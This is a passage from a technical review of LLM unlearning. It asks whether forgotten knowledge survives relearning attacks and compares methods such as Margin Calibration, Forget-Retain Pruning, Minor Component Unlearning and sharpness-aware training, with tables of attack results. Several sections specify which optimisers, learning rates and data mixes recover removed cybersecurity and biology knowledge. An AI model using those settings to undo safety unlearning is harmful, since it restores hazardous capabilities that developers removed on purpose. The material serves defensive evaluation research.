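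Not all of the improvement comes from damage. When the researchers attacked the calibrated gradient-difference model and asked about the author from Taipei, it produced a fluent sentence saying that the name was "not provided".

It's also unclear how much the retrained reference matters. A second version of Margin Calibration, for developers who don't have one, uses the original model's margins as the target. The unlearned models are mostly below those margins already, so the hinge has very little effect. This version also replaces the KL term with one that protects margins on the retain set. The average score after the attack was still only 0.20, though utility fell to 0.07. The paper attributes the low score to the original unlearning loss, which keeps running. If so, continuing that loss alone for another 80 steps might have produced much of the same effect, but the ablations don't include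 such a run.

### Do the two results conflict?

In one study, models quickly relearned what they had forgotten even though their outputs had been nearly perfect, but in the other, changing the outputs reduced recovery. The studies differ in what the models had to forget, how hard the attacker tried, and whether the reference faced the same attack.

| | Oracle matching | Margin Calibration |
|---|---|---|
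| What the models forget | A language or two arithmetic operations | Facts about invented authors |
| How the original model learned it | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning |
| Outputs before the attack | Almost identical to the reference's | Usually far past the reference's margin |
| Data for the main attack | 2 to 8 million tokens | 20 questions and answers |
| Learning rates | Best of ten | One |
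| Same attack on the reference | Yes | Not reported |

Twenty TOFU questions and answers probably come to no more than a few thousand tokens, so the attacker in the language experiment had thousands of times as much text. A larger attack narrows Margin Calibration's advantage. With 100 examples instead of 20, the calibrated models' average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27, while the uncalibrated models' stayed at about 0.42. RMU's rose from 0.03 to 0.32. Margin Calibration kept its advantage under other changes to the attack, including fine-tuning all the weights and directly raising the margin.

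The outcome of a relearning attack can depend entirely on the details of the attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) ran relearning attacks on several unlearned TOFU models and on the retrained reference. With plain stochastic gradient descent, no model recovered anything, and with the Adafactor optimiser, every model lost its general abilities, so neither attack could be used to distinguish secure from insecure forgetting. A low score after a single attack is therefore weak evidence of secure forgetting unless the same attack succeeds on a model known to be vulnerable.

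The test material also favours Margin Calibration, because TOFU contains only facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's corrected experiment suggests that such facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* does offer a mathematical bound on what an attacker can achieve. If each of N training steps moves the weights by at most s, then

gap after ≤ gap before + NsG + ½NLs² + a small constant

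where G is the steepest slope of the margin with respect to the weights and L measures how quickly that slope can change. If unlearning pushes the gap far enough below zero, N steps can't bring it back. But G and L depend on the weights, and two models with the same outputs can have very different values. Oracle matching suggests why this matters, since the student that kept its original weights responded much more strongly to the same training.

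The bound is also too loose to guarantee anything here. The calibrated NPO model was 4 nats below the reference, and the bound allowed the 20-example attack to raise the margin by up to 335 nats. The measured rise was 7.2 nats. For gradient difference, the gap was 91 nats and the measured rise was 102. In both cases the attack apparently more than closed the gap, though the study measured the gap and the rise on different samples and at slightly different positions. The answers still didn't fully return, so a low margin can't be the only thing that limited their recovery.

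The two results are compatible. Oracle matching shows that a model can have the right outputs and still relearn easily. Margin Calibration shows that pushing a model well past the reference can make a small attack less effective, but it also makes the model considerably less useful. It doesn't show that accurately calibrated outputs make forgetting secure, because it rarely produced them. A fairer test would bring a calibrated model and a retrained reference to the same level of general ability, then fine-tune both on the same forgotten examples, at several learning rates and for hundreds of steps.

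## What predicts how well forgetting resists fine-tuning?

Outputs alone can't show whether forgetting is secure, so several researchers have looked for a better predictor in the weights, gradients or representations. A rough formula shows what it would have to capture. Suppose an attacker takes one fine-tuning step of size η on a loss ℓ, and let z be the logit of a forgotten answer that is not in the attacker's data. The step changes z by about

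−η ∇ℓ · ∇z

where both gradients are taken with respect to the weights. The answer returns quickly if the attacker's data move the same weights that it depends on. This is why one training step on one fact partly brought back the others in the toy model with a closed gate, but not in the one with erased strengths.

### How long relearning takes

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, fine-tune an unlearned model on the forget set and add up its error along the way:

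delay = Σ (error after t steps − lowest achievable error), summed over t

The test for image classifiers runs plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 100 epochs and records the share of forgotten images that the network gets wrong after each epoch. In one comparison, the average error over the run was 44.9% for a retrained network, 8.4% for SCRUB and 4.3% for continued training on the retain set.

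The delay score depends on both the starting error and the speed of relearning. If the error decays as E exp(−rt), its total over time is E/r, so doubling E raises the score as much as halving r. SCRUB's low score may therefore partly reflect weak forgetting. In one of the main experiments, the SCRUB network still classified 64% of the forgotten images correctly before any relearning, compared with 47% for a retrained network.

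For a convex loss and gradient descent with a suitable step size, Tran and Woo derive the bound

delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (forget loss − its minimum)

λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss across all directions in weight space, and their ratio, λ₁/λ_d, is the condition number. When this ratio is large, the loss surface resembles a long, narrow valley. Steps must be small to stay stable across the valley, so progress along it is slow.

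This is an upper bound on relearning time, so relearning could still be almost immediate. A guarantee of secure forgetting would need a lower bound. The loss of a deep network is also not convex, and it often has directions with no curvature, which would make the condition number infinite and the upper bound useless.

The bound inspired a method called Influence Eliminating Unlearning. Each update is

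θ ← αθ + (1 − α)N − η∇retain + cη∇forget

where N is a fresh set of random weights. Gradient ascent is there to raise the forget loss, and the noise to raise the condition number. Tran and Woo expect repeated mixing to return the weights to something like a random initialisation. But most of the noise cancels when many independent draws are averaged. With α = 0.9999, one of their settings, it settles at under 1% of its normal size, so without training the weights would shrink almost to zero. The noise term therefore acts mainly as strong weight decay.

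Gradient ascent contributed little once that term was present. When a ResNet had to forget half its Tiny ImageNet training images, its accuracy and privacy scores differed from a retrained network's by an average of 0.031 with ascent alone, 0.026 with noise alone and 0.028 with both. When it had to forget 30%, the average differences were 0.024, 0.024 and 0.027, respectively.

The classifiers treated with noise scored consistently well on delay, but the benefit disappeared in the image generator Stable Diffusion, where Tran and Woo had to relearn with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They added their two components, noise and ascent, to an existing method for removing nudity. Noise alone cut the share of nude images from 41% to 22%, but it also made relearning slightly faster, reducing the delay from 538 to 524. Adding ascent reduced it further, to 517.

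### Which weights unlearning changed

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that resistance to relearning depends on how far unlearning moves the weights, measured by L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes). A mismatch loss instead increases the distance between output distributions. *Distance Is Not Enough* objects that L2 distance ignores which weights moved.

Its clearest example is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with random noise added to its weights. The noise moved the weights by 404, nearly as far as the 443 for the paper's own unlearning method. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and did not rise when the researchers fine-tuned the noisy model on retain data. The model had hardly forgotten anything, yet it would look secure if judged by how far its weights moved and how little accuracy recovered.

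The paper's alternative is the forget–retain alignment gap. Take a weight W that multiplies some input, and let a_f and a_r be the typical size of that input on forget and retain text. The weight's importance to each set is

F = |W| a_f / a_r and R = |W| a_r / a_f

With D as the squared change in each weight, the gap is

cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The gap is large when unlearning has concentrated on weights that matter more to the forget set.

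The gradient for a weight is proportional to the weight's input. If that input is close to zero on retain text, fine-tuning on retain text can barely change the weight, so an unlearning edit to it should survive. This reasoning is weaker against an attacker who has some of the forget set, because those examples reactivate the input.

The paper tests how well the gap predicts recovery in 30 unlearned Llama models, fine-tuning each on both the forget and retain sets. It reports a rank correlation of −0.78 between the gap and the amount recovered, compared with −0.36 for L2 distance (−1 would mean that a larger gap always goes with less recovery). Excluding the models treated with the paper's own method, the correlations are −0.74 and −0.10.

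However, the scores printed for the individual models do not reproduce the result for the gap. With the paper's own method excluded, these scores give exactly the reported correlations for L2 distance. For the gap, they give about −0.3 at each model size, while the paper reports −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding in the printed scores is too small to explain the difference.

The gap also can't rank methods that change nearly all the weights, as the paper partly acknowledges. Among four such methods in the 1-billion-parameter model, recovery rose with the average gap, the opposite of what the gap should predict. NPO had the smallest gap and the least recovery, RMU had the most of both, and gradient ascent and gradient difference fell in between. So far, the gap is mainly useful for telling selective edits from diffuse ones.

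The evidence that selective edits help is better. Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), the paper's own method, sets 3% of the feedforward weights to zero, choosing large ones that matter more to the forget set. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that a model completes word for word once it has the beginning. After FRP removed twenty TOFU authors, one epoch of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets raised extraction strength from 0.062 to 0.121. With gradient ascent, it rose from 0.033 to 0.486, and the model's utility rose from zero to 0.601.

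FRP lowers utility to 0.408, compared with 0.593 for the retrained reference, so some of its advantage could come from damage to the model. But among models with similar utility, FRP still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less than RMU.

### Why the settings of a relearning test matter

*Distance Is Not Enough* also varied the attack. The table gives extraction strength for the 1-billion-parameter model after it unlearned twenty authors. The RMU and NPO models come from separate runs. Except where noted, the attacker fine-tuned on both the forget and retain sets for one epoch.

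| Fine-tuning | Retrained reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| AdamW, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| SGD, 10⁻⁴ | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Adagrad, 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
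| AdamW, 10⁻⁵, retain set only | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁵, forget set only | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁵, ten epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

When the attack used AdamW, a variant of Adam, RMU appeared secure at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ but was badly compromised at 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴, the attack damaged every model and recovered little.

Plain SGD probably recovered nothing because its steps were too small. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so at the same nominal learning rate it usually moves the weights much further than SGD does. Adagrad, which also rescales gradients, recovered a lot at the same rate. SGD might have worked too with a higher learning rate.

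The choice of fine-tuning data mattered just as much. RMU looked secure against an attacker with only the forget set or only the retain set, but not against one with both. The attack using the forget set alone was also much shorter, at around 50 steps, which may partly explain its weakness. Retain data alone would have given nearly as many steps as the combined attack, since it makes up 90% of the examples.

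Ten epochs of fine-tuning recovered most of the forgotten text from every unlearned model, but the retrained reference also rose to 0.365, which must be new learning. Even FRP only slowed relearning and ended at about twice that level.

A predictor that works against one attack may fail against another. The correlations for the alignment gap come from a single attack, and Tran and Woo's delay scores for classifiers come from SGD.

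### Which directions in the representations changed

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause in a model's internal representations. They recorded activations from the feedforward layers of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text and applied principal component analysis. A few dominant components, or directions, account for most of the variation, while the many minor components each account for very little.

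For each component, they measured its share of the total change that unlearning caused and the fraction of its own change that fine-tuning then reversed. Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components. NPO, RMU and other methods showed the same pattern.

A simplified model of training gives the fraction reversed after T steps as roughly

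1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. If one component has a hundred times the variance of another, then by the time fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only 2.3% of the change in the second. Intuitively, many examples share the dominant components, so their gradients add up, while minor components reflect details of individual examples and tend to average out.

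The derivation is incomplete because it estimates only the average squared size of the gradients along each component, which doesn't show that they point back toward the original representation. The measurements therefore support the formula better than the proof does.

Xiao and colleagues use this pattern in Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the mean and the leading components from a representation before computing the unlearning loss. They apply it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes feedforward outputs perpendicular to their original values. They also combine it with CIR, an earlier method that filters dominant components out of the gradients.

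They used much the same held-out test as Deeb and Roger. The table gives results for cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. SAM is the sharpness-aware method discussed below.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| Gradient ascent + SAM | 27.4 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
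| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 65.3 |

Fine-tuning completely reversed the forgetting from gradient ascent. MCU alone helped only slightly, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after fine-tuning by another 5.6 points. This benefit held when Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten equally well before fine-tuning. Accuracy afterward was 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it.

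A control experiment supports the focus on dominant components. With CIR, removing 32 mid-ranked components or 32 random directions left accuracy after the attack at about 37%, no better than CIR alone. Only removing the mean and the leading components lowered it further. On biology questions, leaving the mean in place raised accuracy after the attack from 26.4% to 35.4%, worse than the 29.7% for CIR without MCU.

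### Flatness around the unlearned weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small shift in the weights and train the model to withstand the worst such shift. Their approach adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), originally a way to help models generalise. The objective is

minimise over θ: max forget(θ + δ) + λ retain(θ), with the maximum over all shifts δ no longer than ρ

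Here "forget" is an unlearning loss that training minimises, such as NPO's, and λ weights the retain loss. For the forget loss, each update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the forget loss.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises it, which partly undoes the unlearning.
3. Compute the gradient again at this shifted point.
4. Return to the previous weights and apply the second gradient there.

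For small ρ, the inner maximum is roughly forget(θ) + ρ‖∇forget(θ)‖, so the objective penalises steepness as well as a high loss. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low for some distance around it, so a small change to the parameters in any direction brings back little of the old behaviour.

In the toy model, flatness distinguishes hiding from erasing. A shift of length 0.1 can raise the average logit by 1 when the gate is merely closed, but by only about 0.01 when the strengths have been erased. SAM also gives the strengths some gradient when the gate is at zero, where ordinary ascent gives them none, because step 2 reopens the gate slightly before the gradient is computed. This gradient is proportional to ρ, so it is weak when the shift is small.

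In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, SAM did not protect gradient-ascent unlearning on cybersecurity questions. It helped somewhat on biology, where accuracy after the attack was 62.4% with SAM and 69.0% without it, but 62.4% is still close to the original model's 64.0%. One likely reason for the weak protection is that the attack ran for 100 epochs, which could have moved the weights well beyond the small region that SAM protects.

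SAM did much better when added to MLP Breaking and CIR. On cybersecurity it beat MCU, scoring 28.5% after the attack to MCU's 31.6%, with slightly higher general knowledge. MCU did better on biology (26.4% to SAM's 31.4%) and on the years of historical events (30.9% to 36.9%). Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited, which fits its results with gradient ascent better than those with CIR.

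A theoretical result in Tang and Khanna's *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) is another reason for caution. They study a two-layer image classifier trained with descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set. SAM normally helps such a network avoid memorising noise. They prove that SAM keeps this advantage on retained examples but loses it on forgotten ones, where it behaves much like SGD.

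Tang and Khanna's own method splits the network in two and makes the forget loss sharper in one part, the opposite of what Fan and colleagues do. The two proposals don't directly conflict, because Tang and Khanna mainly want the model to forget specific examples and resist attacks that identify training data. But some kinds of unlearning can evidently succeed without a flat forget loss.

### Would a mismatch loss improve these measures?

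None of these papers adds a mismatch loss and measures how it changes their predictor, so what follows is inference from the formulas. A mismatch loss would probably increase the relearning delay, but not necessarily by making relearning slower. It can increase the error on the forget set before relearning begins, and a higher starting error is enough to raise the score. SCRUB, the one method tested here that maximises a KL divergence on the forget set, did not score well.

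I don't expect a larger alignment gap. In each linear layer, the gradient of the mismatch loss is proportional to the layer's input on forget examples, as in gradient ascent. The loss has no term that spares weights whose inputs are also active on retain examples. VLA-Forget and FOM-UL choose which layers to train, but this is much coarser than selecting individual weights.

The same is likely for minor components. A KL penalty acts through the logits, as do gradient ascent and NPO, which both mainly change dominant components, and nothing in the penalty would direct the change toward minor ones.

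Flatness could be misleading with the reverse KL. Its gradient fades once the model is nearly certain of a new answer, so the mismatch loss looks flat there. But the attacker trains on ordinary prediction error, which pushes the model hardest toward the old answer when that answer is unlikely.
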